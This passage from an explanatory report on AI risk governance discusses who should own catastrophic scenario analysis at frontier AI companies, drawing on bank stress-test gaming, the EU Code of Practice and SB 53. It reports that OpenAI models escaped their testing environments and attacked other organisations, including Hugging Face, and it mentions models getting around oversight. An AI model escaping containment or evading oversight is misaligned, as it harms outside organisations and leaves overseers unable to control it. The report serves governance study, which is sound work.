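# Who should own catastrophic scenario analysis inside a frontier AI company

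## What catastrophic scenario analysis involves and what it means to own it

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities could help a person do great harm, and a model could also cause harm that nobody intended. Before a release, the company has to work out how that might happen, largely by writing catastrophic scenarios. These are step-by-step accounts of how its model could contribute to mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control. Scenario analysis means writing these accounts, estimating the likelihood and harm of each, and testing whether the company's safeguards would hold.

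The method is older than AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls it risk modelling and traces it through nuclear power, aviation, finance and other industries. The paper divides it into scenario building, which maps the causal steps from a hazard (the source of a risk) to a harm (the damage that results), and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. It argues that both are necessary, because numbers alone give an incomplete picture of the risk and nobody can weigh trade-offs using scenarios alone. For example, a high score on a hacking test establishes a source of risk, but not who would use the ability, against what target or with what result.

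AI companies have to rely on imagination more than most industries do, because the catastrophes they analyze have not happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts can't estimate the probability of an event that no one has described, so they have to write scenarios first.

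### One scenario, three exercises

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a company's model and use the model to attack a power grid. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who holds them can run it on their own computers, outside the company's control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that every policy it covered commits the developer to protecting the weights of its more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves.

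Scenario analysis of this case begins with the chain of events: who takes the weights, what the model helps them do, how the grid's operators respond and how long the outage lasts. The analyst then estimates the risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe one method, which combines the frequency of attempts, the chance that an attempt runs to completion, and the size of the harm. Analysts can underestimate the chance of completion if they wrongly treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose the attackers must enter a utility's network, stay undetected and then disrupt supply, and an analyst gives each step an even chance (the numbers are invented). If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If one underlying ability decides all three, the chance is 50 percent. Jackson and colleagues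 report that most current risk models assume independence and rarely have grounds for it, since an AI model that is good at one part of an attack tends to be good at the others.

In a stress test, analysts choose a shock in advance and work out its effects. Here the shock is the theft, so they assume the weights are already gone and check which safeguards still work. Account bans, usage monitoring and filters on the company's own servers don't affect a copy running somewhere else. The remaining safeguards are the grid's own defences and whatever caution the company trained into the model, which a competent thief may be able to train out.

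A reverse stress test works backward from a ruinous outcome to its possible causes. The exercise now opens with the grid down for two weeks and investigators finding that the attackers relied on the company's model. The drafters then ask how this could have happened. Theft is one route, but they may also think of a customer using a false identity, a dishonest employee, or a business partner with weak security. Engineers have long worked in both directions. Jackson and colleagues explain that an event tree branches forward from an initiating failure, while a fault tree starts from the unwanted event and maps the combinations of failures that could produce it. At least one AI developer has a framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that sets out catastrophic outcomes first and then develops threat scenarios for each.

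In a recent large-scale example from banking, the European Central Bank told 110 banks in 2026 to assume a fall of three percentage points in their core capital ratio, a measure of their cushion against losses, and to find a geopolitical crisis that would cause it. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* warns that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target, either because they were safer or because their models were not sensitive enough to the danger. An AI company faces the same ambiguity if its staff can reach the two-week blackout only through a far-fetched chain of events. Its safeguards may be strong, or the staff may not know enough about attackers.

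### Seven jobs behind one word

A team that "owns" scenario analysis might write the scenarios, approve them, or take the blame if one comes true, so it helps to break ownership into seven jobs. This division is a working convention rather than an industry standard.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What goes wrong if nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Release plans, new test results, incidents | A brief that names the outcomes to study, the deadline and the reader | Staff study the familiar risks, or start too late to affect the release |
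| Drafting | The brief; knowledge of attackers, targets and accidents | A step-by-step scenario with its assumptions listed | Discussion stays at the level of "cyber misuse", which nobody can test |
| Supplying technical evidence | Model tests, security records, usage data | A dated file of evidence for each step | Drafters guess at what the model can do |
| Estimating | The scenario and the evidence | Ranges for likelihood and harm, with reasons | Every scenario looks equally alarming, or equally remote |
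| Challenging | The draft, the evidence and the estimates | Written objections, each with a reply or a change | The first plausible version becomes the final one |
| Accepting or refusing the risk | The challenged analysis and the company's risk limits | A signed decision to release, delay, add safeguards or stop | The model ships by default, and no one can say who agreed to it |
| Checking the process | Records of the other six jobs | A report to the board on whether the process works | The procedure survives on paper after people stop following it |

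Whoever commissions the analysis decides what the drafters may assume. The ECB kept this role for itself and left the drafting to the banks. It chose the size of the loss and barred the banks from assuming any government rescue beyond measures already approved. Some banks still made another convenient assumption, that they would keep expanding their lending through the crisis. A brief for the grid scenario might forbid the drafters to assume that police catch the thieves in time. The commissioner also decides when an existing analysis is out of date. The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed calendar alone was not enough. A much more capable model or a novel attack would count as new evidence.

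Drafting a scenario and supplying evidence for it require different people more often than companies might expect. The same workshop noted that specialist knowledge and an understanding of how AI changes events in practice are not always found in the same people. To write a power grid scenario well, for example, a company needs both an engineer who has worked on grid control systems and knows which failures cascade, and the team that trained the model, which knows what the model does when a task runs for hours.

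Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and an independent group price them, as insurance underwriters do. They cite a US precedent. In its 2024 data call, the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The program specified the details, including the street corner and the wind, so insurers could not make the event milder to lower their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues derive the value of this independence from a mathematical model, so theirs is a reasoned proposal rather than a finding about AI companies.

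Challenging and checking are also easy to confuse. A challenger disputes the substance, for instance by asking why the draft has power restored in two days when the replacement equipment takes months to arrive. A checker asks whether anyone raised such objections and what became of them. Challenge is effective only if the critics have the competence, incentives and standing to change the result. Its main purpose is to counter softening, which means making a scenario milder, narrower, later or less likely than the evidence supports, whether deliberately or not.

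Even a well-staffed company can leave a risk unmanaged. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes three ways this happens: nobody is responsible for the risk, two teams each believe the other is responsible, or the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time to act on it. The second is perhaps the most likely for theft of model weights, because a security team may see it as a question about model capabilities and a model-testing team may see it as a question about security.

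### The three lines model

Many industries assign such work using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for corporate auditors. The current version, from 2020, separates the people who take and manage risk from those who monitor and challenge them, and both groups from those who audit the whole arrangement. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75 percent of internal auditors said their organisation followed the model, but found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

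First-line roles are those closest to delivering the product. In an AI company, they belong to the research and product teams, whose work creates the risk and who are accountable for results and deadlines. Schuett assigns the lowest level of responsibility to the managers of individual products or research projects, the next to middle managers, and the highest to the executive in charge of research or technology. He advises against dividing responsibility at the top between several executives, because that dilutes it.

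The second line supports the first with expertise and challenges it. For scenario analysis, this means a risk function that does not run research or product. Schuett would have a chief risk officer lead it and report to both the chief executive and the board risk committee, the directors who oversee how management handles risk. Legal and compliance staff also belong here, as long as they only advise. The IIA allows second-line roles to report directly to the board but says they are still "never fully independent from management."

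Internal audit, the third line, tells the board whether the company's risk processes work. Its head answers to the board, which hires and fires that person, approves the audit plan and meets with them without management present. The IIA also gives auditors "unfettered access" to the people, resources and data they need. The board stands above the three lines. It sets the company's appetite for risk and delegates running the business to management. Directors typically meet a few times a year, and Schuett argues that they need an ally inside the company whose information does not come through the executives they oversee.

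External reviewers supplement this structure. They are people or bodies outside the company who examine its scenarios, evidence or reasoning. In the IIA's scheme, they provide additional assurance to satisfy regulators or because management or the board has asked for it. Schuett treats them as a complement to internal audit because they may lack context and companies may hesitate to show them sensitive work. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

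The lines describe roles, not departments, and one team can hold more than one. IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a companion explainer, says that second-line staff who set limits and design controls are "in the kitchen making sausages", so they are doing part of management's work. By that reasoning, a security team that runs the controls protecting the model's weights is managing the risk of theft, even if its title suggests oversight. Someone else has to challenge its view of how well those controls would work.

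### Three tests for a candidate owner

The three lines model gives each group a place but does not specify who should hold each of the seven jobs. Laws and codes of practice assign some of these jobs, and companies have made their own arrangements for the rest. Three tests help judge any of these choices.

Whoever owns catastrophic scenario analysis needs to be independent of shipping schedules, so that they don't lose a bonus, a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues if a scenario delays a release by a month. They also need access to the unreleased model, the raw test results and the security records, along with the skill to interpret them. An auditor with access to every file may still be unable to tell whether a test was fair. Finally, they need the power to change the outcome, so that their objection leads to a different estimate, a new safeguard or a delay, and not just to a paragraph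 in an appendix.

Few candidates pass all three tests. In the grid case, the research lead knows best how the model behaves on long hacking tasks and can order more tests, but is also responsible for meeting the release date. An external reviewer doesn't have that responsibility, but sees only what the company chooses to show and usually cannot stop a release. The board has the authority to stop any of the company's work, but relies on others to explain that work. A chief risk officer falls somewhere in the middle on each test, and how well they do depends heavily on whether the research team shares its evidence early.

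A company also cannot simply give a weak candidate whatever it lacks, because added knowledge or power can reduce the candidate's independence. A reviewer who spends months beside the research team will learn how the model works but may come to share the team's hopes for it. In the IIA's view, no one can be independent of management while taking on management's responsibilities. An internal auditor with a veto over releases would therefore be making the decisions that internal audit exists to examine, and the board would have to find a qualified third party to examine them instead.

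## How scenarios get softened before anyone decides on them

Executives who accept or refuse a risk usually rely on a document containing a scenario, an estimate and a comparison with the company's limit, rather than on raw evidence. Other people have already made dozens of choices about what goes into that document, and any of those choices can soften it. The power grid case, in which thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to cause a two-week blackout, illustrates the main ways this happens.

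### Choosing what to study

The simplest way to soften a scenario is to leave it out of scope. Whoever commissions the analysis might restrict it to misuse by customers, on the grounds that theft is the security team's business. The analysis then contains nothing false about theft, and no estimate for a challenger to dispute. In its 2026 reverse stress test, ECB Banking Supervision similarly found that some banks' simulations had no clear connection to their most important and geopolitically vulnerable portfolios.

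A company can also narrow the scope of scenario analysis for every future release by revising its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Such a change may be reasonable if the company handles the risk some other way, but it still gives the staff who analyze catastrophes less reason to write a manipulation scenario, however capable the next model is.

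If the scenario stays in scope, its drafters may limit its severity to what present safeguards can handle. If the company designed its security to stop criminal gangs, they may write about a gang stealing the model weights, although a foreign intelligence service might want them more. If hospitals have generator fuel for three days, they may choose a two-day blackout. The analysis then concludes that the safeguards hold, but the drafters already assumed this when they set the severity. The ECB tried to prevent this by setting a minimum loss, and about 20 percent of banks chose a harsher one. Even with the loss fixed, several banks projected no meaningful strain on their access to cash.

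### Five small changes

Shading the assumptions is harder to spot because each number can be defended on its own. The table below breaks the grid scenario into five steps, with invented probabilities for the year after release. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened, so the analyst can multiply them.

| Step | Original estimate | Lowered by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to steal the weights | 0.50 | 0.40 |
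| The group copies them | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| It gets the model running and trains out its caution | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| It breaks into a grid operator's control network | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| It keeps the power off for two weeks | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| All five steps | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Suppose the company refuses to accept any scenario with a probability above 0.3 percent. The original estimate is twice that limit, but lowering each of the five steps by a fifth cuts the estimate by about two thirds, so it passes comfortably. Few reviewers would argue over 0.32 versus 0.40 for a single step when nobody has good data on either. A reduction of just over 13 percent at each step would be enough to pass.

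The more steps a scenario has, the easier it is to understate its probability through small changes. In a ten-step scenario, lowering each step's probability by about 7 percent would halve the overall estimate. Detail is still useful, though, because people can test each step against evidence. A drafter can also add a step, such as "the operator's staff miss the intrusion", and give it a probability of 0.5. That is legitimate if the condition is real and not already counted. But if the analyst allowed for alert staff when estimating the chance of a break-in, the new step counts them twice and wrongly halves the estimate.

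The direction of revisions can reveal shading. If honest revisions were independent and as likely to go up as down, all five would go down only one time in 32. A reviewer who looks at the steps one by one will miss that pattern.

Optimism about the response to a crisis has a similar effect. In the ECB's exercise, 40 percent of banks planned to sell portfolios or other assets, and 59 percent planned to suspend or cut dividends. ECB Banking Supervision considered the plans plausible in isolation but doubted that some would work in a crisis, when many banks would try the same thing at once. Whoever drafts the grid scenario might likewise assume that the utility can bring in a specialist firm to clear its network, and overlook that four other utilities need the same firm.

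### Stopping early and arriving late

Success in a test for a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a difficult hacking task can do it, but one that fails might succeed after two more weeks of testing with better tools. Ending the tests early therefore tends to lower the estimated risk, even if nobody deliberately changes the estimate. Similarly, if a team drafting scenarios stops after finding two ways to steal the model's weights, it will report a lower total risk than if it had gone on to find a third and a fourth.

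An accurate scenario can also arrive too late to matter. A credible theft scenario delivered two months before a release might lead to a month of extra security work. By two days before, the company has announced the date, booked the computing capacity and promised the model to customers. Acting on the same evidence would now mean a public cancellation, so executives are likely to demand much more certainty. The people who wrote the scenario may know this and tone down their conclusion, recommending something the company can still do, such as closer monitoring after launch.

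### Moving the line

When an estimate exceeds the limit, the company can change the limit or change what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's early definition covered incidents that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or kill or severely harm many people, according to a 2024 Washington Post story republished by the Sun Journal. Under a definition like that, if an analyst cuts the estimated cost of a blackout from $250 billion to $90 billion, the blackout no longer meets the economic threshold and counts as a catastrophe only if the casualty estimate is high enough.

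Applying a probability limit to each scenario separately is a less obvious way to soften the analysis. Three independent routes to a blackout, each with a probability of 0.2 percent, all pass a 0.3 percent limit, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 0.6 percent.

Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds, since the early ones were partly guesswork, and a revision made before testing a model may reflect something the company has learned about the risk. But a company that revises a threshold after seeing the results has to explain why it didn't notice the problem sooner.

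A reverse stress test is supposed to be harder to soften because it fixes the ruinous outcome in advance, but staff can still dismiss the path to that outcome as implausible. Suppose they work backward from the blackout and find only one path, through a dishonest employee with access to the weights. If they call it implausible, the exercise ends with nothing to fix. The ECB's results showed that a far-fetched path can mean either that the organisation is safe or that its analysts don't understand the danger. The ECB partly avoided this problem by asking each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to it, which need not be the most likely. At AI companies, a judgment that a scenario is implausible is especially weak evidence, because people tend to judge plausibility by what has happened before, and no AI model has yet contributed to a catastrophe on this scale.

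### Deliberate gaming and honest optimism

Two analysts might both lower their estimate of the chance of a successful theft from 0.40 to 0.32, and produce identical spreadsheets, for different reasons. One knows 0.32 is too low but wants the release to go ahead. The other helped build the security system, has watched it defeat every practice attack, and trusts it.

Researchers can check whether estimates fall furthest where the estimator gains most from a low figure. If they do, random error is a poor explanation. But the pattern doesn't establish dishonesty, because people with a stake in the answer may accept welcome evidence quickly and check unwelcome evidence twice without noticing. Whoever assigns the work therefore has reason not to rely on integrity alone. A code of conduct might deter an analyst from deliberately lowering an estimate, but it wouldn't stop an honest analyst from unknowingly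 producing one that is too low.

### How banks adjusted their own risk models

Banks provide much better data on this than AI companies do, because European regulators publish detailed stress test results. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU-wide tests, gives banks a hypothetical recession. Each bank uses its own models to project its losses over three years, assuming its balance sheet stays the same. Supervisors then review the projections.

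Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 tests for 50 banks. Projected loan losses could have changed between the two for three reasons: a different recession scenario, different loans on the bank's books (its exposures), or a different model for turning the scenario into losses. The two economists, who worked at the US Federal Reserve, could not see the banks' models, so they reconstructed approximations from the published results. For corporate and retail loans separately, they fitted an equation of this form:

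log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

Here l is the loss rate that a bank projected for its loans in a given country and year. F combines the assumed GDP growth, unemployment and inflation in that country into a single measure of how bad the recession is. β measures how strongly the bank's losses respond to F, and α captures the bank's usual level of losses. Niepmann and Stebunovs fitted the equation separately to the 2014 and 2016 results. They could then apply the 2014 models to the 2016 recession and loans, and the 2016 models to the 2014 recession and loans.

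| Projected loan losses in the adverse scenario | 2014 recession and loans | 2016 recession and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

In 2016, then, the banks' projected losses came to €179 billion, but their models from two years earlier would have produced €237 billion. In a summary article, *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), Niepmann and Stebunovs put the difference at around 28 percent. (The totals in the table imply 33 percent. The lower figure matches a logarithmic difference, which is the measure the working paper uses for individual banks.)

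The left-hand column is perhaps more revealing. The 2016 models gave much higher losses for the 2014 recession than the 2014 models did, so banks had not simply become more optimistic. Each year's models produced the lowest losses on the test that banks actually used them for.

The effect varied widely between banks. Keeping the old models would have cost the average bank the equivalent of 1.7 percent of its core capital, but an average of 15 percent for the ten banks that benefited most from the change. Some banks' new models predicted higher losses instead, particularly where the 2014 models had underestimated them. As a result, the models' overall ability to predict real loan losses barely changed, and a supervisor who checked only overall accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

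Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the banks facing the largest increase in losses from the new scenario were the ones whose model changes reduced losses most, even after controlling for changes in the riskiness of the loans. A innocent shift to safer borrowers, for whom a better model should predict lower losses, therefore doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The reductions also tended to be larger for bigger loan portfolios, where they would help the bank more. Investors do not seem to have believed that the loans were safer. When the results came out, shares in the banks with the most favourable model changes rose more than others, but so did the cost of insuring against those banks' default. This makes sense if investors expected supervisors to demand less capital, which would leave more money for shareholders and less protection for lenders.

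The 2016 test had no pass mark, so no bank could fail it, but the results fed into each bank's capital requirements, and that seems to have been incentive enough. Niepmann and Stebunovs can't say definitively how the banks managed it. They point to the complexity of banks' internal models, which gives banks room to hide adjustments, and to the possibility that supervisors paid less attention to banks whose models had performed well.

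Kok, Müller and Pancaro, economists at the European Central Bank, later repeated the analysis in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking* (2019). They used confidential data on 85 banks that had taken part in both years and found the same pattern. It was stronger among the banks in the EBA's own sample, presumably because they relied more on internal models. The economists describe this as an indication of gaming, with two caveats. The method does not account for the fact that loan losses depend partly on default rates at the start of a test. The published results also mix the banks' figures with corrections that supervisors had imposed, but the economists checked this using the banks' original submissions, and their results largely held.

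*Back-testing European stress tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017), however, compared the losses implied by earlier tests with the losses banks later made, and found the tests informative. For the EU as a whole, it detected no bias in the scenarios or in the estimated losses across banks of different sizes and ownership, though it found some sign of underestimation in countries whose banking systems were already weak. A test can rank banks roughly correctly even if some of them understate their own losses, so these findings are compatible with the other studies, but they are a reason not to dismiss self-made estimates as worthless.

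Research on ordinary bank capital rules, rather than stress tests, also supports the link to incentives. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks after regulators began letting them use their own models to set capital requirements. The banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they stood to gain more. An earlier version of the paper found that the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates.

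Loans shared by several banks allow a neater comparison because the banks are assessing the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than others in the same loan syndicate, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they were less informative.

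Pressure makes the problem worse. In *Is bank risk under-reported?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), Begley and co-authors found the same kind of underreporting in large banks' trading businesses. They concluded that self-reported risk was least informative when accurate measurement mattered most. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is probably the last few weeks before a release the company badly wants.

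### Reports of compressed testing at OpenAI

Most of the public evidence from AI companies is about time pressure, and nearly all of it is about OpenAI. In spring 2024, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4o, the first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety team members felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. According to the story in the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

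OpenAI disputed part of this. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but accepted that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but conceded that the schedule was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. He also said that if the tests had found anything alarming, OpenAI would have released an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. This was a real safeguard against results arriving late, because it gave executives an alternative to cancelling the launch. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyze them. So even if the tests were complete, there was little time to challenge the results. The company said it would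 allow more time in future.

A year later the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. Eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated safety framework. A former employee told Obsolete that, even from inside OpenAI, it had been hard to tell what the company had promised on safety or whether it had kept those promises.

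Shorter testing isn't necessarily less rigorous, because automated tests run faster than they did in 2023 and evaluators can reuse what they learned from a similar earlier model. The reports that testing has fewer resources and is less thorough come from unnamed people, and OpenAI has not published the hours and methods behind each release in a form that would confirm or refute them.

The accounts from 2026 are more serious because an incident followed. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The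 company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. In its own technical report, covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees who say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dispute could make remaining staff more cautious about putting their names to an alarming scenario.

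These reports are good evidence of late delivery and of pressure to end the search early, but none describes anyone lowering a probability or rewriting a scenario. The 2026 emails suggest that warnings reached people with authority and did not change the schedule. The reports give no basis for ranking OpenAI against its competitors, whose employees may have talked less to reporters.

### What carries over from banks

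The bank studies are most useful as a warning about who builds the model. The EBA chose the recession, set the method and timetable, and published the results, while supervisors compared the banks' projections with those from their own models. Some banks still appear to have adjusted their figures. Supervisors had closed off most other ways to soften the results before the banks began, so the 28 percent measures little beyond shaded assumptions. An AI company usually chooses its own scenarios, estimates and limits, and outsiders rarely see the numbers, so it can soften its results in those other ways too.

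Just as banks tailored their models to each test, an AI company that finds its new model far more capable than the last one may revise its method of estimating risk, for respectable technical reasons. If the estimate then stays flat, readers can't tell whether the safeguards improved or the method became more lenient. Niepmann and Stebunovs could separate the two because they had loss rates for 50 banks in two years, but nobody outside an AI company could do the same today.

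The size of the effect in banks doesn't carry over to AI companies, because a bank's loss projections rest on large numbers of loans and years of defaults, whereas the five probabilities in the grid scenario are expert guesses. A reduction as large as the banks' would lower the grid estimate from 0.6 percent to about 0.45 percent, still above the 0.3 percent limit, so the example assumes considerably more shading than the European average. But an AI company can underestimate a rare catastrophe for years without seeing any contrary evidence, while a bank's optimism eventually shows up in its loan losses.

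Incentives also differ between banks and AI companies. A bank that projects lower losses could get a lower capital requirement and have more money for its shareholders. Staff at an AI company may gain from releasing on time, but some took the job because they worry about catastrophes, and the complaints at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026 suggest that employees do resist. That probably makes deliberate gaming less common than in banking, but it offers little protection against honest optimism or a fixed launch date.

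An outsider who produces the estimates can still have a motive to soften them. In the US stress tests, the Federal Reserve makes its own projections. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and co-authors, which found that the Fed appeared to bias its published results upward for large banks, to prop them up, and downward for poorly capitalized ones, to discipline them.

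## Which duties laws and codes of practice already assign

The EU has the most detailed rules on how companies should divide up this work. Its voluntary code separates the executives who own a risk from the one who assesses it. California and New York mostly require a company to publish its own arrangements and keep to them.

### Scenarios without a named author

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is for companies with the most advanced models and covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms that arise from the most advanced capabilities. Every company that signs has to analyze at least four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control;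 and harmful manipulation. The power grid case qualifies because the Code mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A signatory has to write manipulation scenarios even if its own framework, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025, no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk.

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail. It doesn't specify who should write or review them, although they affect how hard the company tests a model and whether outsiders test it at all. When testers try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, they must at least match the skills of the attackers in the scenario, so a scenario about a criminal gang sets a lower minimum than one about a foreign intelligence service. The company can also skip outside evaluation of a model that is no riskier than an earlier one, provided that its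 test scores are no higher and the company foresees no materially different scenario.

### The Code's four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 divides systemic risk management into four responsibilities and describes a model arrangement for them that closely follows the three lines model.

| Responsibility | What it covers | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
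| Ownership | Managing the risks, the processes for assessing and reducing them, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, with duties passed down to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring those processes, "including conducting risk assessments" | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product |
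| Assurance | Telling the board whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate |

The Code comes closest to assigning scenario development in Measure 8.1, with the words "including conducting risk assessments." Its glossary defines systemic risk assessment as identifying risks, analyzing them and determining whether they are acceptable. Identification includes developing the scenarios. If "risk assessments" has this meaning in Measure 8.1, the executive who conducts them is responsible for the scenarios, and that executive can't run research or product. The glossary also defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a chief risk officer couldn't leave the assessments to others and just monitor.

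This inference has weaknesses. The phrase omits the word "systemic", which would clearly invoke the definition. The sentence could also mean that the executive monitors the assessments while someone else conducts them. The full definition may also be too broad to apply here, because it would have the chief risk officer decide whether a risk is acceptable, a job that the three lines model leaves to management.

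A head of research could argue that the scenarios belong to the first line instead. The Code describes ownership as managing systemic risks, "including the systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". This phrase uses the defined term in full, and the same rule about "including" makes the assessment process part of an owner's minimum duties. The head of research could add that executives who are accountable for a risk but have no part in analyzing it may treat the analysis as someone else's paperwork.

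The two passages are easiest to reconcile if managing a process is different from carrying it out. On this reading, which seems the better one, the head of research would make sure that the assessment happens, supply the evidence and act on the result, while the risk function would conduct the assessment and be responsible for the scenarios. The risk function wouldn't have to write every word. A chief risk officer could ask the engineers who trained the model for a draft of the steps that depend on its abilities, and then revise it, because the restriction on running research or product applies only to the executive.

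The model arrangement also leaves a gap in the theft case. An executive who runs the security controls protecting the model's weights may not run research or product, so the arrangement would let that person assess how well their own controls work.

### How much freedom the Code leaves

The model arrangement is only one way to comply with Measure 8.1, which requires signatories to define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them among the board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors, in a way that suits the company's structure. A company that follows the whole model arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have done this. A company whose head of research conducts the assessments loses that presumption but hasn't necessarily broken the Code. Developers don't have to use the Code. They can show that they comply with the AI Act in other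 ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, can see when signatories depart from the model arrangement. Their safety frameworks must describe how they allocate responsibility, and the office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. Signatories must also report how they decided to proceed with each model. If they change the framework, they must record how and why, which makes it harder to change a threshold unnoticed.

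Measure 8.2 addresses the test of access by requiring management to oversee the allocation of enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. A risk team that can't get computing time for an extra hacking test can cite this measure, though the Code sets no minimum budget.

Measure 8.3, on incentives and independence, is weaker. It requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and take appropriate steps to ensure a balanced approach to risk, but most of the useful detail is in a list of example indicators. One is that staff who assess risk have incentives and enough independence to encourage an unbiased assessment. Others are that people can challenge decisions, that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company doesn't retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities. The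 measure doesn't mention release bonuses or specify who sets the chief risk officer's pay. A company could tie that pay to an on-time launch and still argue, though weakly, that its culture is healthy overall.

The rules are lighter for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger "small mid-caps". A single director can be mainly responsible for oversight, and the board can review the process periodically instead of relying on an internal audit function. One executive must still support and monitor risk management, but the provision for smaller companies doesn't repeat the ban on that person also running research or product. A company with few staff may have no one else to appoint, but its model could help cause a two-week blackout just as a large company's could, and the person assessing that risk is more likely than in a large company to be the one who wants to release the model.

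### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework describing their approach to ten subjects. One of these is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that the company implements its processes. The framework must also cover how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The section doesn't mention scenarios, a chief risk officer, a board committee or internal audit. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

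A company also has to describe its approach to third-party assessment and, with each new model, publish the extent to which third parties were involved. It could presumably report no involvement and still comply. An earlier draft would have required an annual independent audit from 2030, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law does not.

SB 53 is more demanding about internal use. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. A company that writes scenarios only shortly before a release would have little to put in these summaries, even though its staff may use a model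 for months before customers do.

The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An analyst who deliberately lowers a published estimate could therefore put the company in breach, but an optimistic estimate is probably allowed if it is honest and reasonable. Employees must have an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, and the law protects them from retaliation.

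### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit

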